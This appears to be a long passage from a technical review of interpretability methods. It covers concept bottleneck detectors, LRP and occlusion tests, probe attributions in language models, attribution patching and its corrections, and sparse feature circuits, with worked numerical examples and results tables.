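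Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, applied LRP to bird models and measured how far each map's brightest point was from the marked bird part. The model they measured predicted concepts with 96.85% accuracy. The average distance for LRP was about 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. The distance was similar for the plain gradient and about a third larger for integrated gradients. Relevance usually covered the whole bird and was often strongest at the eyes. Concepts with similar scores had similar maps.

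The similarity between maps could come from the method. Furby and colleagues used the α1β0-rule in the seven convolutional layers nearest the image, and this rule tends to produce the same map whatever relevance it starts from. Gradient maps do not have this weakness, but their brightest point may just be noise.

### What the training labels leave open

A detector can learn to use the wrong part of an image without making any errors in training. Suppose 95% of birds with a brown back have a brown tail, and 95% of other birds do not. A "brown tail" detector that looks only at the back would be right 95% of the time. If brown backs and brown tails always occurred together, it would be right every time, and training on the labels would not teach it to look at the tail.

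In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested this with pictures of three playing cards. Each card is a concept, and the output is the type of poker hand. They used LRP to measure what share of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the card the concept named. An even spread would put about 33% on that card.

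| Training pictures | Concept accuracy | Positive relevance on the named card |
|---|---|---|
| Random cards, 52 concepts | 99.93% | Mostly 70–80% |
| Varied cards for each type of hand, 52 concepts | 99.91% | Mostly 70–80% |
| The same three cards for each type of hand, 11 concepts | 99.99% | Low for most concepts |
| Varied cards, but no concept labels in training | 50.25% | About 30–40% |

The models trained on fixed hands had the highest concept accuracy but mostly misplaced relevance. In their training pictures, the two and four of hearts appeared only together, so the labels could not distinguish them. The four of clubs appeared in two different hands, and its detector put relevance on the right card. The detector for the five of clubs also put a high share of its relevance on the right card, but detectors for other cards in the hand put relevance on the five too. The five was the only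 card unique to that hand, so the network may have used it to recognise the whole hand.

In this experiment, LRP found the right region when training on the labels favored using it, so the method can work on a bottleneck model. This makes it more plausible that the problem in the bird maps lies in the detectors rather than in LRP, although separate cards are much easier to tell apart than the parts of a bird.

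The usual CUB labels have the same weakness as the fixed hands, because every photograph of a species gets the same list of concept labels, set by majority vote over that species' photographs. A network could therefore get every label right by recognising the species and outputting its list. Male and female mallards share one list although they look different, and a tail can be labelled present when it is outside the picture.

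*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the species labels agree with the labels for individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. A detector that scores 95% on the species labels therefore probably reports some features that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. The photograph labels also contain errors, since each comes from a single annotator, and annotators sometimes marked parts that were out of view.

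Labels for individual images do not always solve the problem. On chest X-rays, Furby and colleagues compared models trained on labels for each image with models trained on a few fixed combinations of findings. With fixed combinations, the maps for all findings highlighted similar areas. Image labels gave more distinct maps, but for every finding, on average less than 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the areas radiologists had marked. The fixed combinations did better for "lung opacity", perhaps because those models used that area to predict every finding.

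### The edit that separates the two explanations

To find out whether the map or the detector is at fault, the analyst has to change the evidence and measure the concept score again. In the wheel example, the analyst would make three edited versions of the photograph. The first replaces only the wheel with a different object, and the second replaces only the road with a different surface. The third makes a change of similar size elsewhere, to show how much the score moves when an edit merely disturbs the image.

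| Changing only the wheel | Changing only the road | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the score | Has little effect | The heatmap is wrong |
| Has little effect | Lowers the score | The detector relies on the road |
| Lowers the score | Lowers the score | The detector uses both |
| Has little effect | Has little effect | Either is enough, or the evidence is elsewhere |

In the last case, changing the wheel and the road together would show which possibility is correct. Even when only the road seems to matter, the wheel might raise the score if the road were absent.

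Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran part of this test in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024). They masked the region of either the named concept or an unrelated one, and measured the average change in the concept prediction, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Ordinary bottleneck model trained on | Named region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|
| Squares and triangles | 0.500 | 0.052 |
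| COCO, photographs of everyday objects | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB, photographs of birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |

In the first dataset, the shape in one position can't be predicted from the shapes elsewhere, so the network can only guess a shape once it is masked. This produces an average change of 0.5 if squares and triangles are equally common. In the bird images, masking the named part had hardly more effect than masking another part. For example, covering a bird's tail did not change the predicted tail colour. Raman and colleagues think the network infers the tail's colour from the body or head.

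The bird result is better evidence against the detectors than a misplaced heatmap, because it involves no attribution method. But it shows only that the tail was not necessary. The detector might use the tail when it is visible and rely on the body otherwise. Recolouring only the tail would test this, because the tail and body would then provide conflicting evidence.

In a harsher test, Raman and colleagues searched for the most damaging change outside the concept's region. In the network trained on squares and triangles, such a change could move a prediction from 0 to 1, although ordinary masking of unrelated shapes hardly affected predictions. Worst-case sensitivity is therefore a poor guide to the evidence a detector uses on ordinary images.

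Training on more varied combinations of concepts made predictions more consistent between images with the same concept label. Raman and colleagues also give a theorem on how accurately a detector can predict one concept from several others. (Their bound gets tighter with each additional concept, which can only be right if the others don't largely repeat the same information.)

### Detectors that see only a small patch

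Saralajew and colleagues avoided unreliable heatmaps by building a detector whose evidence they could locate exactly. For each concept, the detector scores every 33-by-33-pixel patch and keeps the highest score. The concept score therefore comes from a known patch, and if that patch is on the wrong part of the bird, the error is not due to an attribution method.

They trained this design on species labels and on photograph labels, and checked how often the highest-scoring patch was close to the part the concept named. With species labels, it was close for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With photograph labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. The detectors trained on species labels had evidently learned to use the head, which is distinctive, as a sign of the species and all its other features. Training on photograph labels reduced this reliance on the head, but detectors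 for some parts were still unreliable: the patch was close for only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts.

Saralajew and colleagues then tested the models trained on species labels by blurring parts of the birds. For the patch-based detector, whose scores range from −1 to 1, blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.437 on average. That was 0.355 more than blurring a random area did, but only 0.153 more than blurring an unrelated part did. The drop was much larger for head concepts (0.755) than for the others (0.135). Without the comparison with unrelated parts, the overall average would have looked like good evidence that the detectors used the parts they were named after.

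They ran the same test on a concept embedding model, a bottleneck model that represents each concept by a vector as well as a score. Blurring the named part lowered its concept score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by only 0.034, and a random blur had half that effect. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Information about the species can reach the output through the vectors without appearing in the scores, so even a perfect attribution of the concept score would miss some of the evidence behind the prediction.

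Restricting detectors to small image patches also makes their scores less informative about the species. In a network whose features could draw on the whole image, a simple classifier identified the species from the concept scores alone 72% of the time. With 33-pixel patches, accuracy fell to 43%, not far above the 37.5% that the best classifier achieved with human concept labels for each photograph. Much of the extra information therefore seems to come from outside the patch, although Saralajew and colleagues note that changing the network may have altered more than its field of view.

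### Training a detector to use the right region

Schwalbe notes that concepts are hard to locate from labels that apply only to a whole image. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) tries to improve localization with concepts that a language model proposes, such as "black beak". *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses images in which people have marked the regions. Its model, EA-CBM, computes an evidence map for each concept and averages it to get the concept score. Training rewards evidence inside the marked region and penalises evidence outside it. It also encourages the score to fall when the named region is disturbed, but not when a similar region elsewhere is disturbed.

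To test localization, Yan and colleagues drew a 90-pixel square around the brightest point of each map and counted a hit if the square touched the marked region. This test is generous, since the square can touch a small region even when the brightest point is outside it. On CUB, EA-CBM scored 98.4%, and the best of twelve other models scored 56.2%. Without the training on regions, the same design scored only 17.8% but predicted the concepts just as well, so concept accuracy did not reflect the difference in localization. With regions marked in only 5% of the training images, EA-CBM still beat the other models on all six datasets.

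However, a well-placed map does not prove that the detector uses the region it highlights, because by the layer where EA-CBM computes its map, the features at one position can already contain information from the rest of the image. A bright spot on the tail might reflect information from the head.

Yan and colleagues provide direct evidence that a concept detector can locate a region without its score depending strongly on that region. When they left out the part of training that disturbs regions, the localization scores hardly changed. But removing the named region then lowered the concept score by only 0.10 to 0.84 standard deviations, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.20 to 3.26 for the full model. They used a different removal procedure from the one in training, so the full model had not simply memorised its response to one kind of damage. In both versions, removing a control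 region had an average effect of at most 0.21.

### Which words raise a probe's score?

Probes in language models raise the same question about words. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to recognise the relation between two things in a sentence, such as "crosses" for a bridge and a river. The probe reads the outputs of attention heads just before the model writes the second name. Each head's output is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens, so the probe's decision can be split in the same way:

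TokenScore(j) = Σ_m ΔW_m × x_m(j)

Here x_m(j) is the part of the probe's m-th input that came from token j. ΔW_m is that input's weight for the predicted relation minus a weighted average of its weights for the other relations. A positive score means the token contributed evidence for the predicted relation over the others.

In a sentence about a bridge, "crosses" rightly had a high score, but so did "bridge". A probe that relied on "bridge" would often be right, because bridges usually cross something, but it would fail on a sentence about who designed a bridge. To measure how common such shortcuts were, Popovič and Färber listed the words most typical of each relation in the probe's training examples and compared them with the token scores. The scores closely matched the typical words of the relation the probe had chosen in only 5.3% to 7.7% of wrong predictions.

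This suggests that most errors have another cause, but it is weaker evidence about correct predictions, since a shortcut can still produce the right answer. Each list also came from only five examples per relation. By the middle layers, the activations at "bridge" may contain information from the surrounding words, so a high score there doesn't show that the word itself was responsible. Replacing "bridge" with "tunnel" while keeping "crosses" would test that directly.

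In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced probe scores to interpretable features in earlier layers of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Although they designed the toxicity probe's training data to separate toxic intent from particular keywords, two features in the first layer carried most of the signal they found. One responds to insults about people's intelligence or sanity, and the other to strong expletives and slurs. For sentiment, the most informative feature was about equally active on positive and negative prompts, so it probably detects the kind of text rather than the opinion in it. For truthfulness, one of the main features responds to place names, which were common in false training statements such as "The Capital of France is Berlin".

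Palit and colleagues checked the traces by removing the features that appeared in the trace of the probe score but not in the trace of the model's next word. For toxicity, this lowered the score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. For truthfulness, it lowered the score only from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next word in 25% of cases. In a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, the same removal had almost no effect on the truthfulness score.

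These tests removed whole groups of features, so they support the toxicity trace as a whole but do not measure the individual effects of the slur feature or the place-name feature. Editing the text could measure those effects. For toxicity, an analyst could put the same slur in a threat and in a neutral report that quotes the threat, then rewrite the threat without the slur. For truthfulness, changing "Berlin" to "Paris" corrects the statement but keeps a place name, so a probe that responded only to the presence of place names would give both versions about the same score.

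## How well do backward methods predict interventions in language models?

Changing "Berlin" to "Paris" in a prompt can show whether a truthfulness probe responds to place names, but not which parts of the model carry the information. Activation patching can locate those parts by replacing one component's activation with its value from another prompt and measuring the change in a score. The score can be a probe's output or the model's preference for one word over another.

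The difficulty is the amount of computation, because each replacement needs its own forward pass (a run of the model from input to output). In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons to test for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They count each neuron once per token because its activation differs between tokens. Averaging over many prompts multiplies the number of forward passes.

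### One gradient for every patch

Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, estimates all these effects together:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the source prompt and store every activation.
3. Run one backward pass from the score on the original prompt and store the gradient at every component.
4. For each component, multiply the change in its activation by its gradient.

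If a is the component's original activation and a′ its value from the source prompt, then

estimated change in the score = (a′ − a) · ∇s(a)

This is the first term of the Taylor expansion of the patch's effect. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the procedure takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, however many components the model has. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda therefore estimates a saving of about 30,000-fold.

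In the small network, let the original input be (2, 1, 1) and the source (1, 2, 1). The gradient is (2, −1, 1), so attribution patching predicts that replacing x1 lowers the wheel score by 2 and replacing x2 lowers it by 1. Both predictions are right, but replacing both inputs together lowers the score by only 1, not 3, because either replacement is enough to switch off the spoke detector. Adding accurate estimates for single patches can therefore give the wrong estimate for their combined effect.

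The edge version estimates the effect of one connection. In a transformer, every attention head and feed-forward block adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and later components read from it. An edge links an earlier component u to a later component v that reads its output. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate what would happen if only v received the replaced output:

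estimated change in the score = (a′_u − a_u) · ∂s/∂(input of v)

This still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. In the small network, it separates the two routes from x2, giving −2 through the spoke detector and +1 through the outline detector. An analyst can then keep the edges with the largest absolute estimates as a circuit, a small part of the network that performs the task. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) scored all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds.

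The method fails completely with some scores. One is the KL divergence between the patched and original outputs, a common measure of the damage from a patch. It is zero when the outputs are identical and positive otherwise, so the original run is at its minimum. The gradient there is zero, which makes every estimate zero. Syed and colleagues avoid this by using scores such as the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for two possible next words.

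### Useful rankings from inaccurate estimates

Nanda compared the estimates with real patches in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should end with "Mary". The two agreed well for attention heads' outputs, queries, keys and values, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first feed-forward block. Nanda's explanation is that a linear estimate suits small changes, and replacing the whole stream is a large one. The first block also seems to work like an extension of the word embeddings. The model has only about 50,000 tokens, so moving smoothly from one token's embedding towards another's may pass through values that are meaningless to the model.

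Syed and colleagues tested whether edge estimates could recover circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand, though those circuits are themselves imperfect. The estimates did better on two of three tasks than ACDC, an algorithm that prunes edges using real patches.

On one task, completing the documentation of a Python function, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects, and the fitted line suggested that they were too large by a factor of about two. The effect of an outlying edge levelled off as the activation moved from its original value to the replacement, which the slope at the start could not predict. The estimates ranked edges well enough to pick out many of the right ones, but they were poor measurements of the edges' effects. Running ACDC on the edges that the gradient method kept improved the result further.

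In a search like this, overestimates do little harm, because the analyst can patch the highest-ranked components and find the mistake. An important component with an estimate near zero is a bigger problem, because the analyst won't check it.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of such misses, one of which is saturated attention. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is higher by 6. Softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.998. If a patch makes the scores equal, that weight falls to 0.5. But softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.015, which is more than 30 times too small.

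Their fix recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key, then multiplies the actual change in the weights by the gradient of the score with respect to those weights. The estimate is linear only in the steps after the attention weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less extra compute than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the score and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −9.9, and the estimated total drops to 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

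To expose such components, Kramár and colleagues use a method called GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputes the estimates each time, and averages their absolute values. It needs a backward pass for every layer. In this example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect raises the estimate to 10. In a 24-layer model where the whole indirect effect runs through one layer, the average would be about 0.53. That is still not the correct effect, but it is less likely to be missed.

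AtP\* combines the two repairs. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Ordinary attribution patching already beat methods that patch random or fixed groups of components, and AtP\* missed fewer important components. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellations tend to differ between prompts.

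They also propose a check for large effects that the ranking missed. The analyst patches random subsets of the low-ranked components and compares the average effect of subsets with and without each component. This gives a statistical upper limit on the largest missed effect. The limit assumes that effects roughly add up, so two components that can replace each other could still go undetected.

### Following the whole patch

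Integrated gradients also works when the curve is flat or bends. With enough steps, it recovers the effect of patching a component if only that component's activation changes along the path. But each component then needs its own path. With ten steps, the 1,024 heads of the language model Llama-3.1-8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, according to Zhang and Wang. Patching those heads directly takes 1,024 forward passes, so this version is useful as a reference but doesn't save compute.

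Another version uses less compute because it moves all components together, so each step needs only one forward and one backward pass. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits Hanna and colleagues with adding integrated gradients to edge attribution patching. Moving the components together changes what the attributions measure. For example, let the score be s = h1 × h2, and let a patch raise each factor from 1 to 2. Patching either factor alone raises the score by 1. Patching both raises it by 3, which the joint path divides between the factors, giving each 1.5.

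*GIM* (2025) modifies the backward pass to counter a different property of softmax, its redistribution of attention between tokens. Suppose two tokens carry the same value and each has half of a head's attention. If the attention score of one falls, softmax moves weight to the other, and the head's output doesn't change. The first token then looks unimportant under both the gradient and a real patch of its attention score, although the head was using it.

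GIM's estimates can therefore differ by design from the effects of single patches. In Zhang and Wang's main comparison, GIM predicted those effects significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. In another comparison, which used a different error measure on attention heads in Pythia-410M, GIM had a lower error than attribution patching (2.6% against 4.4%).

### Relevance in place of the gradient

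Relevance patching (RelP), by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

estimated change in the score = (a′ − a) · ρ

LRP gives a component a relevance of a × ρ, where a is the component's activation and ρ is its relevance per unit of activation. For a ReLU network with the 0-rule, ρ equals the gradient, so replacing the gradient with ρ, as RelP does, changes nothing. In a transformer, ρ differs from the gradient because RelP holds the normalization divisor and part of each smooth activation function constant.

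The activation function GELU shows why this can help. At an input of −0.75, GELU outputs −0.17 and its slope is almost zero. Ordinary attribution patching therefore predicts almost no change if a patch raises the input to 0, but the output rises by 0.17. RelP predicts this rise correctly because it uses the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point, which is 0.227. If the patch raises the input to 1, the output rises by 1.01 and RelP predicts only 0.40. This is much closer than the gradient's estimate, but RelP is not guaranteed to be accurate in general when the replacement value isn't zero.

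Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested attribution patching and RelP on 100 pairs of name-completion prompts. The two prompts in each pair differed only in who gave the object to whom. The score was the logit difference between the two names. For each of eight language models, they computed the correlation between the estimated and measured effects. Each cell shows the correlation for attribution patching first, then for RelP.

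| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20, 0.99 | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01, 0.96 | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51, 0.97 | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50, 0.95 | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72, 0.98 | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 |
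| Qwen2-7B | 0.47, 0.62 | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91, 0.95 | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 |

For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation rises from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with RelP. Attribution patching was usually already good for attention outputs, and in GPT-2 Small it was slightly better than RelP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention and suggest that choosing rules more carefully could help. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP's best correlation was only 0.62, so the results for small models may not carry over to large ones.

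Correlation also misses some errors. It is still 1 if every estimate is double the measured effect, and one dominant component can hide errors in the rest. For example, if the measured effects are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 and the estimates are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 100, the correlation is above 0.998, even though the estimates reverse the order of the four smaller effects.

In another experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the SAE features that Pythia-70M uses to match a verb to its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They kept the features with the largest estimated effects, set everything else to its average activation, and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

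faithfulness = (score of the circuit − score with everything averaged) / (score of the full model − score with everything averaged)

About 100 features accounted for most of the performance, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, while using the same amount of compute as ordinary attribution patching. This test is closer to what an analyst wants than a correlation because it runs the selected features as a group. However, the circuits also included error terms, which hold whatever the autoencoders failed to reconstruct. Removing those terms from the residual stream severely damaged performance, so the nameable features did not carry all the evidence.

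### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang add the second-order Taylor term, ½ δᵀHδ, to the ordinary estimate, ∇s · δ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Computing H would be impractical for a large model, but the correction uses only the product Hδ, which a second backward pass can compute by differentiating ∇s · δ.

They also turn the correction into a warning sign, the reliability score:

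R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇s · δ|

An R near zero means that curvature barely changes the estimate, and an R near 1 means that the correction is about as large as the estimate. For the score h² with h falling from 3 to 1, the estimate is −12 and the correction is 4, so R is 1/3. If h instead rises from 1 to 3, both are 4, so R is 1. In Pythia-410M, an R threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong, so the threshold is more useful for choosing which estimates to check than for choosing which to reject.

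Most of the curvature that matters comes from the rest of the network. The full second derivative was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates only for the neuron's own curvature made them far worse than leaving them uncorrected.

If the change is large, a single correction can overshoot or fall short. The remedy is to divide the patch into K steps and correct each one. For the score h³ with h rising from 1 to 3, the true change is 26. The gradient alone predicts 6, one corrected step gives 18, and two corrected steps give 24. Doubling the number of steps reduces the error from 8 to 2, which is consistent with Zhang and Wang's proof that the upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

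The error is measured on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of all true effects. The selected tasks are completing names and recalling facts.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
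| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | Not run |

Five steps of the correction remove more than 80% of the error for names in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B. The correction reduces the error only slightly for facts. In Gemma-2-9B, the largest model tested, the error hardly changes.

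With equal compute, five corrected steps and ten steps of integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction did better on the other two. Zhang and Wang also report that the correction beat integrated gradients with 35 steps on names in Pythia-410M, using less than a third of the compute. That comparison overstates the correction's advantage, because integrated gradients had a lower error with 10 steps (17.3%) than with 35 (18.5%). In theory, the error of integrated gradients should approach zero as the steps increase, so this rise suggests that something besides curvature contributes to the measured error in this case.

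Correcting heads one at a time takes at least two backward passes per head, whereas a single forward pass measures a head's effect exactly. Zhang and Wang describe correcting all components together in two backward passes, but the joint product includes interactions between components. For h1 × h2, this joint correction would change the estimate for each factor from the correct value of 1 to 1.5, which is also the value integrated gradients gives along the joint path.

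Better estimates can change which components an analyst finds. One head in GPT-2 Small, which detects repeated names, had the seventh-largest true effect on name completion but ranked only 27th by attribution patching. Its reliability score of 1.32 flagged the estimate as doubtful, and correcting the estimate moved the head up to 12th.

Ordinary attribution patching needed much less improvement for SAE features. For about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 Small, its estimates already had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the measured effects. A single feature is usually a small part of the residual stream, so replacing it is a small change that a linear estimate predicts well.

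### Learning from a few exact measurements

An analyst can also patch a few components and use the measured errors to correct the other estimates, without computing the curvature. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) calls this approach Guided-AP. The method first patches a sample that includes components with large and small estimates. Within one prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, so the method adds the sample's median error to every estimate it has not checked. It uses its remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

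The comparison method spent the same computing time only on patching the components with the largest estimates. With 256 patches per layer, Guided-AP's average error was 17% to 26% lower than that method's across three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, and 14% to 18% lower in Qwen3-32B. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the largest components instead, the overall error rose in eight of nine settings.

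Both methods still found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects in Gemma-2-9B. The correction mainly improves the many smaller estimates, so it adds little for someone who only wants a short list of important neurons.

Errors can also recur across prompts. On factual completion, corrections learned from earlier prompts lowered the error in each head's average effect by 75% to 79%, without any patches on the new prompts. On name completion in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52%. The earlier measurements had favoured heads with large estimates on particular prompts, whose errors on those prompts were probably atypical. A learned correction therefore needs checking on some new prompts before use.

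### Standings on a shared benchmark

*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for comparing such methods. Its circuit track tests whether the components and edges a method selects can perform the task at a range of circuit sizes. Researchers can develop a method on public test data, but its leaderboard rank depends on a private test set.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions each did particularly well on circuits. Both strategies reduce the influence of any one noisy gradient.

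Zhang and Wang have since tested their correction on six model-task combinations from the public data, so their results do not place it on the leaderboard. The benchmark measures how well a circuit performs and how far it deviates from the full model. With five steps, the correction beat edge attribution patching and the joint version of integrated gradients on both measures in five of the six cases.

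The exception was name completion in Gemma-2-2B, where joint integrated gradients scored highest on the performance measure (3.29 against 2.15 for the correction) and plain edge attribution patching deviated least from the full model. This measure can exceed 1 because a circuit that keeps only helpful edges can favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The best-performing circuit is therefore not always the one that behaves most like the full model.

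### What agreement with patching leaves out

An estimate that matched every patching result would still have the limits of the patching experiment. Components that detect English text, or the need for a name, have nearly the same activations on both name-completion prompts, so patching them has almost no effect. Attribution patching and RelP multiply by the change in activation, so they also give these components scores near zero. Their scores can therefore correlate perfectly with patching results even though all three methods omit part of how the model produces the answer.

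The choice of score also hides some components. A component that raises the logits of "John" and "Mary" equally does not affect the logit difference, even if the model would never output a name without it.

A gradient estimate can be informative even when it disagrees with patching. Nanda points out that the effects of the backup heads in GPT-2 Small can cancel over the whole patch but not partway through it, so the gradient may indicate an effect for a backup head where the full patch shows none. The gradient mispredicts the patch in this case, but it reveals a component that matters when others fail.

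Changing the source prompt can also change the circuit. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which changing the type of replacement, the wording of the template or the design of the contrasting prompt led to different circuits for the same task. The paper proposes a method that needs no contrasting prompt and instead computes gradients for several paraphrases of each example, then ranks components by the directions those gradients share. On 12 tasks in two small models, the method performed about as well as edge attribution patching or better.

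An analyst who stays with patching can vary the contrast between prompts to find different components. Swapping the order of the names in the first clause tests for components that track position, and introducing a third name tests for components that detect a repeated name. Finding the components that detect that a name is needed requires a source prompt that calls for another kind of word.

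## How are features in language models traced to earlier features?

An attention head or a feed-forward block usually handles many concepts at once, so patching the component can show that it matters but not which of those concepts matter. Tracing one concept to earlier concepts requires smaller units that each represent roughly one nameable thing, as SAE features are meant to do. Researchers now link these features into graphs that run from the words of a prompt, through features in successive layers, to the model's output.

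### Features and the error they leave

An SAE rewrites an activation vector a as

a = Σ_i f_i v_i + b + error

Here f_i is the activation of feature i, v_i is its direction and b is a constant. The error is the part of the model's activations that the features do not reproduce. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that the error made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model.

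Marks and colleagues keep the error as a separate term, so the sum still equals the original activation and the model's output doesn't change. They can then treat each feature as an earlier concept in the model and differentiate with respect to it, replace it, or remove it.

A small error can still have a large effect. Suppose a layer's activations are (10, 1) and the features reproduce (10, 0). The error, (0, 1), is only about 1% of the activations' squared length. But if a later feature depends only on the second activation, its whole input comes from the error, so the trace ends at the error instead of at an earlier feature.

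### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues look for the features behind one behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are". They start with pairs of prompts, for example "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a score, the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They then take four steps:

1. Estimate how much the score would change if each feature or error term took its value from the other prompt.
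2. Keep the features and error terms whose average effect exceeds a threshold.
3. Estimate the effect of each link between them in a similar way, and drop the weak links.
4. Set everything outside this circuit to its average value and measure how much of the model's performance survives.

The estimates use gradients averaged over ten steps because ordinary attribution patching underestimated some effects in the earliest layers. When there is no natural second prompt, the baseline is zero.

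Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance at matching verbs to subjects, the task that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues later used to test RelP. When Marks and colleagues instead removed features from the model, removing only a few destroyed its performance, even with every error term left in place. Hundreds of neurons had to be removed for the same effect. They measured the circuits only from layer 2 upward, because the earliest layers respond to particular words that may not recur in the test sentences.

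A circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" was made small enough to label by hand. One route detects whether the subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs. Another carries the same information past the inserted clause, with the help of features that detect where such clauses begin. The circuit has 86 nodes (features and error terms) but a faithfulness of only 0.21, which means it recovers about a fifth of the model's performance and omits most of the computation, even if every label is right.

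### Removing a cue from a classifier

In the same work, Marks and colleagues used a circuit to correct a classifier. They had trained the classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels could not separate profession from gender.

Researchers traced a profession classifier's output to 67 features and read the texts on which each feature was most active. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

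| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without the 55 features that people judged irrelevant | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, after retraining on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Without 55 features chosen using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Without 55 neurons chosen using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
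| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match a person's gender about 50% of the time. The people who read the features had no labels that separated gender from profession, yet the features they chose worked as well as those chosen using such labels. This is strong evidence that the circuit contained the features responsible for the unwanted cue, because the researchers measured the classifier's behaviour after the change. But gender is easy to recognise in biographies, and a person reading example texts could miss a subtler cue.

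### Replacing the feed-forward blocks

SAE features describe the activations before and after a feed-forward block, but not the nonlinear computation inside it. A gradient through the block only approximates how the later features depend on the earlier ones.

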